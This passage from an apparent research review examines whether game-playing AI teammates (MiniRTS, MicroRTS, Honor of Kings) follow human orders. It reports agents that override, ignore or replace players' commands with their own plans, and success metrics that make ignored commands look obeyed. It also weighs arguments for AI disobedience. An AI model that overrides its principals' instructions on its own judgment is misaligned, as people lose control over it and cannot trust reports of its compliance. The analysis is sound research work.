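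RED had the best average rank, 2.3, followed by Switch at 2.4, Joint at 2.5 and pure RL at 2.8. Random rankings would average 2.5. RED's lead over Switch amounts to about three places across all 30 rankings, too little to show that people found RED more obedient. All four executors, including the one that often ignored orders, received almost the same number of first-place votes. Xu and colleagues suspect that volunteers favoured whichever executor they met first, because they spent a long time with it while learning the game. They suggest a separate practice stage for future studies.

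Volunteers won clearly more games with RED than with Switch or Joint. They won about as many with RED as with pure RL, so obedience made little difference to how often they won.

Obeying an order that seems poor can help a team win. Some volunteers liked dragons because they sounded powerful, but dragons are expensive, and a player who builds them early usually loses to the first attack. The executors trained by reinforcement learning therefore preferred cheaper units. Xu and colleagues describe a volunteer who noticed that the scripted opponent always attacked early and ordered several guard towers to survive the first waves before ordering a workshop and dragons. With four dragons ready, the volunteer typed "scout the map". RED flew them around until they found the enemy, then attacked without a further order and won. An executor that overruled the dragon order would have blocked a plan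 it was unlikely to discover on its own. The developers selected this single game, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

### What the copying loss misses

RED's training limit does not establish how obedient it is. Leenders and colleagues point out that the copying loss measures obedience only indirectly. It compares the agent's actions with what people did, and people can follow an order badly. If an executor is given the order "attack" and targets a nearly dead enemy that the human missed, it obeys at least as well as the human did, but the mismatch raises its loss.

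The loss is also an average, so it may barely change when the executor starts disobeying a rare order. Suppose the loss starts at 3.0 for every kind of order and then doubles for "retreat", which makes up 5% of the data. The average rises by 5%, to 3.15. This is well within the 10% increase that Xu and colleagues allowed, though the executor may now ignore "retreat" altogether. And because the recordings contain only situations that human teams reached, the loss doesn't measure obedience in positions that only a stronger player would reach.

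Xu and colleagues call the loss a potentially "very misleading signal". When they varied the mix of human and self-played games, the loss ranged from 2.92 to 3.15, but the executor correctly predicted between 68.5% and 69.2% of human actions. They also found that RED departed from human play most on "attack" and "defend" orders and hardly at all on "mine" and "stop". They believe these departures are improvements, which is plausible, but disobedience is also hardest to detect on "attack" and "defend" orders.

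### For and against strict obedience

The first argument against strict obedience is that it loses games. RED won 57.8% of games without orders, about five times its 11.0% win rate with orders from the instructor model.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved a general version of this point. They consider a robot that uses a person's orders to estimate what the person wants, and then takes whichever action serves that best. Its advantage over a robot that always obeys is

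Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

If the robot makes the best possible estimate from a correct model of the person, Δ is never negative, and it stays at zero only if the person never gives a poor order. Δ can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys.

The proof assumes that the model of the person is right, and I think this assumption is the weakest part of the case for disobedience in games.

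In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model left out some of what the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that followed every order. They recommend erring on the side of obedience until such models improve. An executor trained only to win has this flaw, because it is trained as if winning were the player's only aim. If a player orders dragons for fun, such an executor will treat the order as a mistake.

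Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should be able to refuse harmful orders, as a guide dog refuses to step in front of a car. The dog is right to refuse because it can see the car and its handler cannot. In Xu and colleagues' study, however, volunteers could switch off the fog of war when they played to win, but the executors could not, so an executor that refused an order might have overruled someone who knew more.

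Refusing orders can also fail even when each refusal is justified. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) describes "safety traps", in which an assistant keeps preventing harm but the person never reaches the goal. Similarly, an army that declined every risky attack would keep its units alive without ever winning.

Obedience also makes a teammate easier to predict. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, tested the value of predictability with 30 people playing a missile-shooting arcade game, not a strategy game. Software helped them aim. Some helpers always missed in the same direction and others missed at random, but all were equally accurate overall. People performed better with the consistent helpers, trusted them more and found the task less demanding, probably because they could correct for an error they expected.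 A teammate that reliably obeys offers a similar benefit, because if an attack fails, the player learns that the order was bad. If the teammate sometimes substituted its own plan, the player couldn't tell whose decision had failed.

People also seem to like being in charge. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) found that participants playing the cooking game Overcooked rated AI partners as more effective and enjoyable when they could set the partners' behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports that when targets were scarce in a target-collecting game, 82% of participants preferred an agent that gave way to their choices over one that ignored them. Neither study used a strategy game or showed that people would accept losing most of their matches in exchange for control.

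For one player commanding an army, strict obedience is still the better default, because a lost match does little harm and the loss falls on the player who gave the order. When an order looks like a slip, Mirsky's proposal includes milder responses than refusal, such as asking what the player meant or suggesting another plan, but RED's executor can do neither. The case for strict obedience is weaker in a team of five, where one player's order can lose the match for the other four.

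## Checking whether an order changes what the AI does

The copying loss is a poor measure of whether an executor obeys orders, so Leenders and colleagues gave each command its own test, which a program can check against the state of the game. By the end of training, their executor passed these tests about as often as they required. But when they compared games that differed in a single order, some orders did not change what the units did.

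The executor's units often met a command's condition after receiving it, which is called adherence. But they behaved much the same when given a different command in the same situation, so the executor lacked controllability, which is how much a command changes the units' behaviour.

### Sixteen commands with a test for each

The experiments use MicroRTS, a small RTS game built for research. Workers gather resources and construct buildings, a base produces more workers, and a barracks produces three kinds of soldier. Light soldiers are fast and cheap, ranged soldiers shoot from a distance, and heavy soldiers are slow and expensive. Generally, light beats ranged, ranged beats heavy, and heavy beats light.

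The executor always has four commands in force, one for each slot in this table.

| Slot | Commands | Example of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | STABILIZE, GROW, HOLD, DOUBLE_BARRACKS | GROW: at least one more worker |
| Army composition | LIGHT, HEAVY, RANGED, LIGHT_HEAVY, LIGHT_RANGED, HEAVY_RANGED | HEAVY: at least three new soldiers, 75% or more of them heavy |
| Military posture | OFFENSE, DEFENSE, SPLIT, FLANK | OFFENSE: the army in attacking positions at least half the time |
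| Workers | ECON_ONLY, HARASS | HARASS: a worker in the enemy's half for 40 checks in a row |

That makes 16 commands and 4 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 192 combinations. A second program, the strategist, chooses a combination. It tallies each combination's wins against each kind of opponent, and estimates which kind it is facing from what its side has seen so far.

Each new command opens a window with a deadline. Under HEAVY, the executor fails if at least three new soldiers have appeared and more than 30% of them are of other types. If the deadline passes without a success or a failure, the result is a timeout. Some commands, including OFFENSE, have no failure condition and can only succeed or time out. If the strategist changes a command before its window closes, that window doesn't count. The success rate is then

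successes / (successes + failures + timeouts)

The target success rate was 0.8 for every command. After each training round, a command's Lagrange multiplier rose by 0.01 times any shortfall from the target, or fell by 0.01 times any excess, within limits of 0.05 and 1. If a command's success rate stayed at 0.6, its multiplier would rise from its starting value of 0.3 to 0.5 after 100 rounds.

### Changing one order at a time

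When training ended, the success rates of the 16 commands ranged from 0.75 to 1.00. Eleven had reached the target, and the other five were within 0.05 of it.

Leenders and colleagues then froze the executor, removed the strategist and tested five of the commands. Every game opened with the same four commands. Once the executor had a base, a barracks, at least four workers and at least one soldier, the program installed either a reference combination (HOLD, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY) or the same combination with one command replaced. Comparing the two kinds of game shows the effect of the replacement.

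The design allowed for up to eight games for each pairing of six settings and three opponents, or 144 in total. Ten ended or stalled before the program could install the commands, leaving 134. The researchers measured what the units physically did, usually over the next 300 ticks (steps of the game clock), instead of reusing the tests from training. They recorded the army's position on a scale from 0 at its own base to 1 at the enemy's.

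| Command (and the one it replaced) | Measure | Success rate in training | With reference | With command | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW (HOLD) | New workers | 0.82 | 0.91 | 2.23 | +1.32 (+1.00 to +1.68) |
| HEAVY (LIGHT) | Heavy share of new soldiers | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (+1.00 to +1.00) |
| RANGED (LIGHT) | Ranged share of new soldiers | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (+1.00 to +1.00) |
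| OFFENSE (DEFENSE) | Army position | 0.79 | 0.469 | 0.463 | −0.006 (−0.017 to +0.006) |
| HARASS (ECON_ONLY) | Share of workers in enemy half | 0.79 | 0.109 | 0.088 | −0.021 (−0.067 to +0.023) |

HEAVY and RANGED changed the type of every new soldier, but OFFENSE did not move the army forward and HARASS did not send workers forward. The success rates did not reflect these differences. HEAVY had the lowest rate of all 16 commands, yet it completely determined what the barracks produced.

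The commands that worked could also change the result of a match. With the reference combination, the executor won all eight games against coacAI, a scripted program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition. With HEAVY in place of LIGHT, it lost all eight. Against obiBotKenobi, the runner-up on the open maps in 2023, it won seven of seven games with the reference combination but one of eight with RANGED. Under OFFENSE and HARASS, the executor won every game, as it had under the reference.

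Only the games against coacAI strictly compare orders from the same state. In all 40 pairs, the two games were identical until the order changed. The other two opponents behave randomly from the first tick, and only one of their 67 pairs matched up to that point. The mismatch hardly matters for HEAVY and RANGED, whose effects were total, but it makes the estimates of smaller differences less precise.

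The design of the network also explains part of the contrast between the slots. A separate component chooses which kind of soldier to produce and gives the requested type a fixed advantage. The researchers trained this component directly to match the order. Posture and worker commands have no such component. The perfect scores for HEAVY and RANGED are therefore weak evidence that rewarding success makes the AI follow orders. GROW is better evidence, because it changed behaviour without a dedicated component. Some of the difference may still come from HOLD, which tells the executor to stop adding workers.

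### Why a success rate can mislead

A command can describe what the executor would do anyway. In an invented example, two executors each receive ECON_ONLY, which keeps workers near home, in 100 positions, and then receive HARASS in the same 100 positions.

| | Workers stay home under ECON_ONLY | Workers stay home under HARASS | Adherence to ECON_ONLY | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor A | 95 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
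| Executor B | 82 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70 |

Executor A has the higher success rate, but only executor B lets a player change what the workers do. Training would not correct executor A either. At a success rate of 0.95, the multiplier for ECON_ONLY falls by 0.0015 each round until it reaches its minimum.

Leenders and colleagues found that DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY both describe what their executor already does when it plays for the game reward. The test for DEFENSE is also easy to pass by accident, because it counts an army as defending when more than 60% of its soldiers are idle between the two sides. HARASS met its condition in 15 of 22 windows in the intervention games, although the order sent no extra workers forward. The same thing happened in MiniRTS. Xu and colleagues' learned-reward agent built the unit it was told to build in 70% to 83% of trials for three unit types and in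 about 2% for the other three, as one would expect if it mostly built the same units regardless of the order.

The success rate also depends on when the strategist gives the order. It can choose OFFENSE only when the executor has at least one soldier, and most of the measurements came from positions where the condition was easy to meet. In constructed positions with six soldiers, the executor passed the OFFENSE test in eight windows out of eight, but its army advanced just as far under every other posture command. In the intervention games against coacAI, which began soon after the opening, it passed in none of eight. The training rate of 0.79 is an average over the mix of easy and hard positions that the strategist and the training schedule produced.

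A command that does nothing can also drop out of use, because it wins exactly as often as the default and the strategist gains nothing by picking it. In the last tenth of training, OFFENSE appeared in only 3% of the strategist's plans against coacAI. The program adjusts a command's multiplier only after a round with at least five results for that command, so a rarely used command gets few chances to improve. Randomly generated schedules still supplied 40% of training games, which kept some results coming in.

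### Evidence from other systems

We can't tell how common this problem is from a single trained executor. Few researchers working on strategy games have looked for it, though Jacob and colleagues' count of misread build orders in MiniRTS was an early check. They chose the orders at random, so the executor could not match them reliably just by playing well. But they checked only the moments when the executor trained something, so they could not detect cases where it ignored an order to build and did something else.

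Another approach is to measure how often an agent succeeds without instructions. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in 3D video games, none of them strategy games. On a set of tasks in the space exploration game No Man's Sky, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 11% for a version trained without language and 60% for expert human players. The 11% estimates how often plausible default behaviour completes a task by luck. It is a check on the tasks more than on SIMA, because the version trained without language is a different agent.

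Robotics researchers have run the closest equivalents of the MicroRTS test, and their results suggest that the problem is widespread. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from models that control a robot arm. One model's average success rate fell only from 97.1% to 69.1%. On one group of tasks it barely changed, from 98.4% to 98.2%, because the scene alone identified the task. When the researchers kept familiar scenes but asked for a different feasible task, the same model did it in 0.4% of trials and carried out the task it had learned for that scene in 78.6%.

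An instruction can also affect which target an AI chooses without affecting whether it acts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, gave a robot model different instructions in the same 100 scenes. The robot reached the named object in 74% of trials with the original instruction and in 72% when the instruction named another object in view, so the words clearly affected its choice. But when the instruction was blank or named an object that wasn't there, the robot still reached for an object in at least 99% of trials. An army might likewise attack whichever target the player names and still attack when the player names none. A test that only compares orders naming different targets would miss this.

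The same doubt applies to any measure that counts how often actions match orders, including the response rates that researchers report for Honor of Kings.

### Putting the paired test into training

Leenders and colleagues propose keeping the training objective but changing the measurement used to adjust each multiplier. It would come from paired tests, which compare two commands from the same state. Executor A's score for ECON_ONLY would then be 0 instead of 0.95, and its multiplier would rise instead of falling.

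They have not yet trained an executor this way. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. All their intervention games took less than an hour, compared with about 180 hours of training, although training would have to repeat the tests many times. Getting matched positions is harder when the opponent behaves randomly. A game that can save its exact state and restart from it would solve that problem, and averaging over more games would reduce the remaining noise.

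Choosing which positions to test is also hard. In the MiniRTS example, with dragons over the town hall, an obedient executor should respond to "attack" and "defend the base" in much the same way. Training that rewarded a difference in every position would teach it to respond differently for no reason. Somebody therefore has to pick positions in which the two commands call for different behaviour.

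An executor needs a good success rate as well as a good paired score. If an order to attack raises the chance of an attack from 5% to 30%, it has a real effect, but a player still can't depend on it.

### Commands and winning

The agent trained with commands played better than one trained without them, although two of the five commands tested had no effect. Leenders and colleagues gave both agents the same amount of training play and the same training opponents, then ran each against 12 other programs for 100 games each. The table shows the results against the four strongest programs, excluding draws. The last column shows the executor's results when one combination was held for the whole game. The researchers had chosen the combination for each opponent in separate trial games.

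| Opponent | Agent without commands | Executor with strategist | Executor with fixed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | 1.0% | 34.4% | 47.0% |
| TMA | 100% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| agent_sota | 61.2% | 92.9% | 89.8% |
| obiBotKenobi | 54.5% | 97.0% | 100% |

The differences between the first two columns are statistically significant for every opponent here except TMA. Against the other eight programs, both agents won at least 96% of games. When the two agents played each other, the one with commands won 97 games out of 100.

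The fixed commands did about as well as the strategist that adapts to its opponent, so these results don't show that adapting helped. None of the differences between the last two columns is significant. The strategist also adapted little. In 1,200 games, it never changed the posture command, and it changed the worker command in only four. The only change it consistently made to the army was switching to RANGED against coacAI.

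Adapting to each opponent also brought little benefit. Holding GROW and LIGHT throughout, with DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY, gave an average score of 0.921. Choosing the best combination for each opponent with hindsight raised this to 0.954. When the researchers chose the combinations using half of the games and scored them on the other half, the advantage disappeared.

They attribute the gain to the executor trained with commands, provided it receives a good combination of soldiers. The armies the two agents built support this explanation. Against obiBotKenobi and agent_sota, the agent without commands built mostly ranged soldiers. When the executor trained with commands was ordered to do the same, it scored only 0.11 and 0.25 against them. The agent without commands had apparently settled on a poor army, while the commands made it easy to try each army and keep the best. But the comparison does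 not isolate the effect of the commands, because the agent without them also lacked the component for choosing soldiers.

Win rate alone doesn't show whether an agent follows commands. In *TacticCraft*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added small networks to an existing StarCraft II agent so that a player could ask for a style, such as an economic opening. Early in training, four versions won 81% to 89% of games against the game's built-in AI, but the three with later results fell to between 14% and 18%. Ma and colleagues interpret the decline as the agent specialising in particular tactics, but it could also mean that the agent was getting worse. Their other main evidence is two case studies. In one, the agent built an unusual number of defensive structures when told to favour its economy. Attributing this to the instruction would require knowing what the agent built from the same position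 when told something else. The training formula they give also penalises any departure from the original agent and contains no reward for following the requested style.

The MicroRTS results come from a single training run per method, so another run might produce an executor that does respond to OFFENSE. All the games in the comparison took place on the same map, one of the three used in training. The intervention games tested only five of the 16 commands directly.

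Above all, the orders came from a program that could choose a command only when its preconditions held. A person might order FLANK with two soldiers, but the command requires four, so the training system would replace it with OFFENSE until the army was large enough. Leenders and colleagues did not test whether players would notice this substitution, or notice that OFFENSE itself changed nothing. Either could be hard to notice, because the army advances anyway when the game is going well.

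## Deciding which player's call to follow

The MicroRTS executor took orders from a single strategist, so it never had to choose whose order to carry out. An agent in Honor of Kings may get requests from four teammates. Gao and colleagues built an agent that puts these requests into a single format, which they call a meta-command. The agent estimates what its own hero would gain by answering each request and follows the most valuable one. Agents also use meta-commands to send requests to humans.

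### A place, an event and 20 seconds

A meta-command has three parts. The location is one of 144 cells in a grid laid over the map. The event is what to do there, such as attacking the dragon. The time limit is always 20 seconds, because expert players in recorded games completed about 80% of their plans within that time.

A hand-written program extracts the location and the event from a human's map signal. A reverse version of the program turns an agent's meta-command into a signal on the humans' maps. No program converts typed or spoken messages, so the agent cannot respond to them.

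A fixed time limit makes requests easier to compare, since they all cover the same period. But a player can't ask for help "until the dragon is dead". If the fight takes 30 seconds, the agent chooses again after 20 seconds and may leave before the dragon dies.

### Three networks

The agent consists of three neural networks, which Gao and colleagues trained one after another.

The predictor proposes a meta-command for the agent's own hero. It learned from recordings of players in the top 1%. For each sampled moment, it was trained to predict where the hero would be 20 seconds later and what it would be doing there. By the end of training, the predictor chose each location about as often as experts did. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between its choices and theirs, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is 0 when they are identical, fell from 4.96 to 0.44. In 2021, Gao,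 Shi and colleagues had already trained a network to predict goals taken from human play, to make an agent's strategies more varied.

The predictor learns where experts go, although the 2023 paper describes it as learning the meta-commands that humans send. The two can differ. A player heading for the top lane may want a teammate to go to the dragon, and a recording of the player's movements does not contain that request.

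The executor controls the hero. It began as a copy of WuKong's trained network and continued to learn through self-play, receiving a new meta-command from the predictor every 20 seconds. In addition to the usual game rewards, it earned a location reward at each step:

location reward = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

Here dₜ is the hero's distance from the target cell at step t. Training maximised the discounted total of the game rewards plus α times the location rewards, so α sets how much reaching the target cell matters.

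The selector decides which meta-command the executor receives. All the players in its training games were agents. Every 20 seconds, each agent had an 80% chance of sending its predictor's first choice to its teammates. The selector learned to estimate the return G from accepting each meta-command:

R = game rewards before arrival + β × game rewards from arrival to the time limit

G = expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

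R₀ covers the current 20 seconds, R₁ covers the next 20, and γ discounts later periods. Gao and colleagues set β to 2, so rewards earned at the destination count double. They reason that going to the dragon is pointless if the team can't kill it in time.

This formula includes no reward for doing what a human asked. The selector takes the game state and the location of each meta-command as input. It processes every meta-command in the same way, so a call from a human gives the agent another option but gets no extra weight.

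### The dragon and the top lane in numbers

In Gao and colleagues' example, one player calls the team to the dragon and another asks for help clearing minions from the top lane. Suppose agent D is four cells from the dragon and agent E is close to the top lane. With invented rewards, the selector might estimate the next 20 seconds like this:

| Agent | Call | Reward on the way | Reward after arrival | R₀ with β = 2 |
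|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Dragon | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 + 2 × 1.0 = 2.1 |
| D | Top lane | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
| E | Dragon | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| E | Top lane | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.3 |

D goes to the dragon and E goes to the top lane. The dragon call is worth little to E because E would arrive near the end of the fight. Later periods can widen the gap. Suppose the minions would damage a turret in E's absence, a loss of 0.5 in the next 20 seconds. If γ is 0.9, the dragon call is then worth 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 to E.

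Doubling the rewards after arrival can change which call the selector follows. Suppose one call offers 0.7 on the way and 0.2 at the destination, and another offers 0.1 and 0.7. The first scores higher with β = 1 (0.9 to 0.8), but the second scores higher with β = 2 (1.5 to 1.1). Doubling also makes the selector more cautious about calls to dangerous places, because a hero's death, which has a reward of −1, counts as −2 if it happens after arrival.

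The executor then takes D to the dragon, as it learned to do from the location reward. If D's distance from the dragon goes from 4 to 2, back up to 3 as it dodges an enemy, and then to 0, the location rewards are 2, −1 and 3. They add up to 4, the distance at the start. Without discounting, every route to the dragon gives the same total, so a detour doesn't reduce it. If the agent leaves again, it loses the reward it gained by approaching. While it stays on the spot, the location reward is zero and only the game rewards affect what it does.

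### The agent chooses what to do there

When an agent accepts a human's call, it keeps the location but replaces the human's event with one it chooses itself. The only part of the meta-command that the executor receives is which of the 144 cells to go to, so it gets the same instruction whether a player wants a teammate to attack the dragon or to hide nearby and watch for enemies.

Gao and colleagues did this because there are too many possible events to write a reward for each one. They rely on the executor to do whatever is best once it arrives, as a skilled human would. This works well for the dragon call, since an agent that reaches the dragon along with two teammates will probably get the most reward by attacking it. It works less well when the caller wants something the agent would not choose, such as waiting in ambush or pretending to attack.

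The substitution also affects which calls the agent refuses, because the selector estimates the value of going to a place and doing what the executor would do there. It may reject a good plan because the executor would carry out a worse one at the same location.

### Reaching the place more often can lose games

A higher α makes the executor more likely to complete its meta-command. Gao and colleagues could raise the completion rate to nearly 100%, but the agent then won far fewer games. Following a meta-command is not always the best choice, and an agent that always tries to reach its destination may die on the way.

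As α increased from zero, the win rate first rose and then fell quickly. The initial rise may have occurred because a mild incentive to finish what it has started keeps an agent from switching goals too often. Gao and colleagues chose α = 16, which gave a completion rate of 82% and a win rate of about 50% against the strongest earlier agents.

The paper notes that the agent's 82% completion rate is close to the 80% for humans, but the two rates measure different things. The human rate is the share of players' own plans that they finished within 20 seconds, while the agent's is for meta-commands from the predictor, which resemble experts' plans. Neither rate measures how often the agent would complete an unusual request from a weaker player.

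### Agents playing with agents

To test the selector, Gao and colleagues compared four kinds of agent:

- The silent agent follows its own predictor and ignores everyone else.
- The random agent picks any of the available meta-commands.
- The nearest agent picks the one with the closest location.
- The selector agent uses the trained selector.

Teams of each kind played 600 matches against WuKong, with every agent able to send and receive meta-commands except on the silent team.

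| Team | Win rate against WuKong |
|---|---|
| Silent | 49.2% |
| Random | 18.5% |
| Nearest | 39.5% |
| Selector | 57.8% |

Receiving calls hurt the team when agents had no good way to choose among them. Even going to the nearest location, which saves travelling time, left the team about ten points worse off than ignoring all calls. The selector agents did about equally well in a second test, in which only one randomly chosen agent could send a meta-command every 20 seconds. This is closer to a normal match, where people rarely signal at the same time.

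The selector's advantage over the silent agents may not come entirely from communication. A silent agent carries out its predictor's proposal without estimating its value, while a selector agent compares several proposals. A silent agent that chose among several proposals from its own predictor might also have done better, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the selector to see what they contributed. They wanted the highest response rate that did not reduce the win rate, because they considered an agent that answers more calls to be more collaborative. Without the component that recognises neighbouring map cells as similar, the response rate fell by 20%, apparently because the selector could not evaluate nearby locations consistently and so missed good calls.

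### Playing with people

The human tests involved 15 expert players (top 1%) and 15 ordinary players (top 30%). The players did not know which kind of agent they had as teammates, and their opponents were always five silent agents. Gao and colleagues increased the agents' total reaction time from 193 to 320 milliseconds to match expert players.

Agents could exchange signals with humans but not with each other. The system used the same selector to choose which calls the agents followed and which calls the humans received. Every 20 seconds, it picked one human teammate at random and used the selector to estimate how much that person would gain from joining each agent's current plan. The agent whose plan had the highest estimate then signaled it to that person.

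| Human players on the team | With silent agents | With random agents | With selector agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| 1 expert | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| 2 experts | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| 3 experts | 8% | 3% | 18% |

*Share of games won against five silent agents.*

A team of five silent agents would win about half its games against an identical team. Replacing one of them with an expert human lowered the win rate to 42%, but an expert playing with selector agents won 54%. Win rates fell as humans replaced more agents, but teams with selector agents still won 10 to 14 percentage points more often than teams with silent ones in every row.

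Agents that complied at random did worse than agents that ignored the human. With random compliance, an expert won 28% of games and an ordinary player won 5%. This agrees with the results for teams of agents, and it is the clearest evidence that an AI teammate needs some way to turn down calls.

Silent agents neither listen nor send signals, whereas selector agents do both, so the win rates do not show how much the team gained from agents following human calls. Part of the improvement may have come from humans following the agents' signals. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one version of the agent that only listens and another that only sends.

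The response rates suggest that the agents' advice mattered. Each figure below is the share of the sender's calls that the receiver acted on.

| Sender | Ordinary players respond | Expert players respond | Selector agents respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary players | 72.3% | – | 61.2% |
| Expert players | – | 74.9% | 73.1% |
| Selector agents | 73.4% | 78.5% | – |
| Random agents | 41.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

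Ordinary players followed 73% of the selector agents' calls, while the agents followed 61% of the players' calls. Experts also followed the agents slightly more often than the agents followed them.

Two entries must come from games outside the design described above. In that design, an ordinary player was always the only human on their team, so players could not answer each other's calls, and agents could not signal each other.

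People were selective too, evidently judging the signals instead of going wherever a circle appeared. They acted on about three quarters of the selector agents' calls but well under half of the random agents' calls, though some of these responses may have been coincidences.

### Why random compliance got mixed ratings

After each game, the players rated their agent teammates from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). The table gives the average ratings from ordinary and expert players, in that order.

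| Question | Silent agents | Random agents | Selector agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reasonably did the agents respond to your calls? | 2.3 / 2.2 | 2.7 / 2.5 | 4.0 / 4.1 |
| How reasonable were the agents' own calls? | – | 1.9 / 1.7 | 4.3 / 4.4 |
| Overall preference | 2.7 / 2.5 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 4.3 / 4.5 |

Players rated random agents as slightly more reasonable than silent ones but liked the random agents much less overall. The wording of the reasonableness scale partly explains this, because 1 meant "No response, or totally unreasonable" and 3 meant that the agents responded but were sometimes unreasonable. An agent that answered some calls badly could therefore score higher than one that answered none.

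The silent agents never responded to a call, so they should have scored 1 on this question, but they averaged more than 2. Players may have thought an agent was responding when it happened to go where they had signalled, or they may have given the agents some credit for playing well. In either case, a player's impression that an agent responds to calls is weak evidence that it does.

Gao and colleagues conclude from the overall ratings that players care about collaboration, but less than they care about winning. Random agents lost more games, but they also sent calls that players found unreasonable, and a teammate who abandons a lane to answer a bad call can be annoying even when the team wins. Comparing ratings from won and lost games for each kind of agent would help separate the effect of losing from that of poor collaboration.

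Ordinary players lost 63% of their games with selector agents but still rated the agents 4.3 overall, so winning cannot be all that matters to players.

### Why experts got more of what they asked for

The selector agents followed 73% of experts' calls and 61% of ordinary players' calls. The selector does not receive a player's rank as input, so the difference must come from the calls themselves or the situations in which players made them.

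The simplest explanation is that experts make better calls. An expert is less likely to call for a dragon fight that the team will lose, so the selector more often estimates that following the call will help. If this is right, the refusals protect ordinary players from their own mistakes.

The selector may also undervalue some calls because of how the agent was trained. The predictor learned from the top 1% of players, and the executor practised only on the predictor's meta-commands. If an ordinary player calls the team to a place where experts rarely go, the executor may play badly there because it has had little practice. The selector would then give the call a low value even if a human teammate could have carried it out well.

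Ordinary players' teams also lost more often, and a team that is behind has fewer good options. A call to attack that is sound when the team is ahead may be reckless otherwise. Researchers could test these explanations by putting calls from expert and ordinary players into the same saved positions and comparing the selector's choices.

Experts are more likely to signal a place where the agent was already going, since its own plans resemble theirs, so some of the gap may not reflect the calls' influence. Leenders and colleagues found the same problem in MicroRTS. The 34% response rate to random agents' calls roughly shows how often a poor call gets a response, but it can't serve as a baseline for good calls, which probably match the agent's own plans more often. A paired test like the one in MicroRTS would measure the effect of a call directly.

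Ordinary players hardly seemed to mind the lower response rate. They gave the agents' responses an average rating of 4.0, compared with 4.1 from experts. They may have found the refusals sensible, or not noticed them, because the game does not tell players when an agent has turned down a call.

### Does agreeing with experts count as following instructions?

Gao and colleagues report that the selector agents responded to experts 73% of the time, about as often as experts responded to each other (75%). They take this as a sign that the selector values calls much as expert humans do. But agents and experts could respond at similar rates while choosing different calls. If an expert and an agent each refuse 25 of the same 100 calls, with no refusals in common, they disagree about 50 of them.

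More direct evidence comes from a single game scene with three meta-commands. The selector sent two heroes to one location, two to another and one to the third, and its choices matched expert players' average rankings. The developers chose this scene, so it can't show how often the selector and the experts agree.

However, if the agent does judge calls as an expert would, there is a good case that this is what following instructions means in a team game. A signal from a teammate is a request, and the person who sends it usually wants to win. When experts leave a quarter of each other's calls unanswered, nobody thinks they misunderstood those calls.

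Milli and colleagues give this view some theoretical support. They proved that a robot that learns exactly what a person wants ends up obeying only the person's best orders, so the share of orders it obeys approaches the share that are optimal. If the selector were such a robot, its response rates would mean that about 73% of expert calls and 61% of ordinary calls were the agent's best available choice.

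But the selector does not learn what a particular person wants. Milli and colleagues' robot estimates this from the person's orders, whereas the game rewards used in training fixed which outcomes the selector favours. A player's call may show that they want to practise a difficult attack or help a friend who is having a bad game, but the selector treats the call only as a place the hero could go.

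The experiment could not reveal this weakness because Gao and colleagues told the participants to win as often as possible, which gave the players and the selector nearly the same aim. The results show that the agent can be a good partner for someone who is trying to win, but not that such a person could direct it towards any other goal.

The other main reason to doubt that the agent follows instructions is that so little of the instruction reaches it. The event is no longer available when the executor acts, and the human's wish does not raise the value of the call. An agent built this way resembles a player who looks at teammates' signals for good ideas. That can be very useful to a team, but it gives the human less control than the word "command" suggests.

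Based on the evidence so far, the agent is better described as taking suggestions than following instructions. This isn't a flaw in a teammate for ranked matches, where all five players share the result, but it matters more if a developer presents the same agent as one that players can direct.

### Giving a human's call more weight

An agent could give weight to a person's request without following every call. Hornig and Mirsky analyse a simple game in which a leader proposes actions and a follower can block them. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless action. Its best policy is to obey unless the action is harmful, even without a reward for reaching the leader's goal. By this standard, the selector refuses too many calls, because it turns down a harmless one whenever another option looks slightly better.

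A MOBA agent cannot apply their rule directly, because it has only an estimate of what will happen. It could follow a human's call unless the best alternative is better by more than some margin m:

follow the call if G(call) ≥ G(best alternative) − m

Setting m to 0 gives the selector's current rule, and a very large m gives strict obedience. In the dragon example, suppose the top lane is worth 1.3 to agent E and nothing changes in later periods. With m = 0.3, E would still refuse the dragon call, which is worth 0.4, but it would accept a call worth 1.1. A game could let players set m and measure how many fewer games teams win at each setting, but nobody has tried this in Honor of Kings.

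Milli and colleagues suggest another safeguard for cases in which the robot may be wrong about what the person wants. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks whether each order could be the best choice under any preferences its model allows. If too many orders fail the check, the robot treats its model as incomplete and keeps obeying. In their simulations, this helped when the model was incomplete and did no harm otherwise. The method would be harder to use in a team game, where a player who repeatedly calls for hopeless attacks may have an unusual aim or just be playing badly.

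### Refusing without a reply

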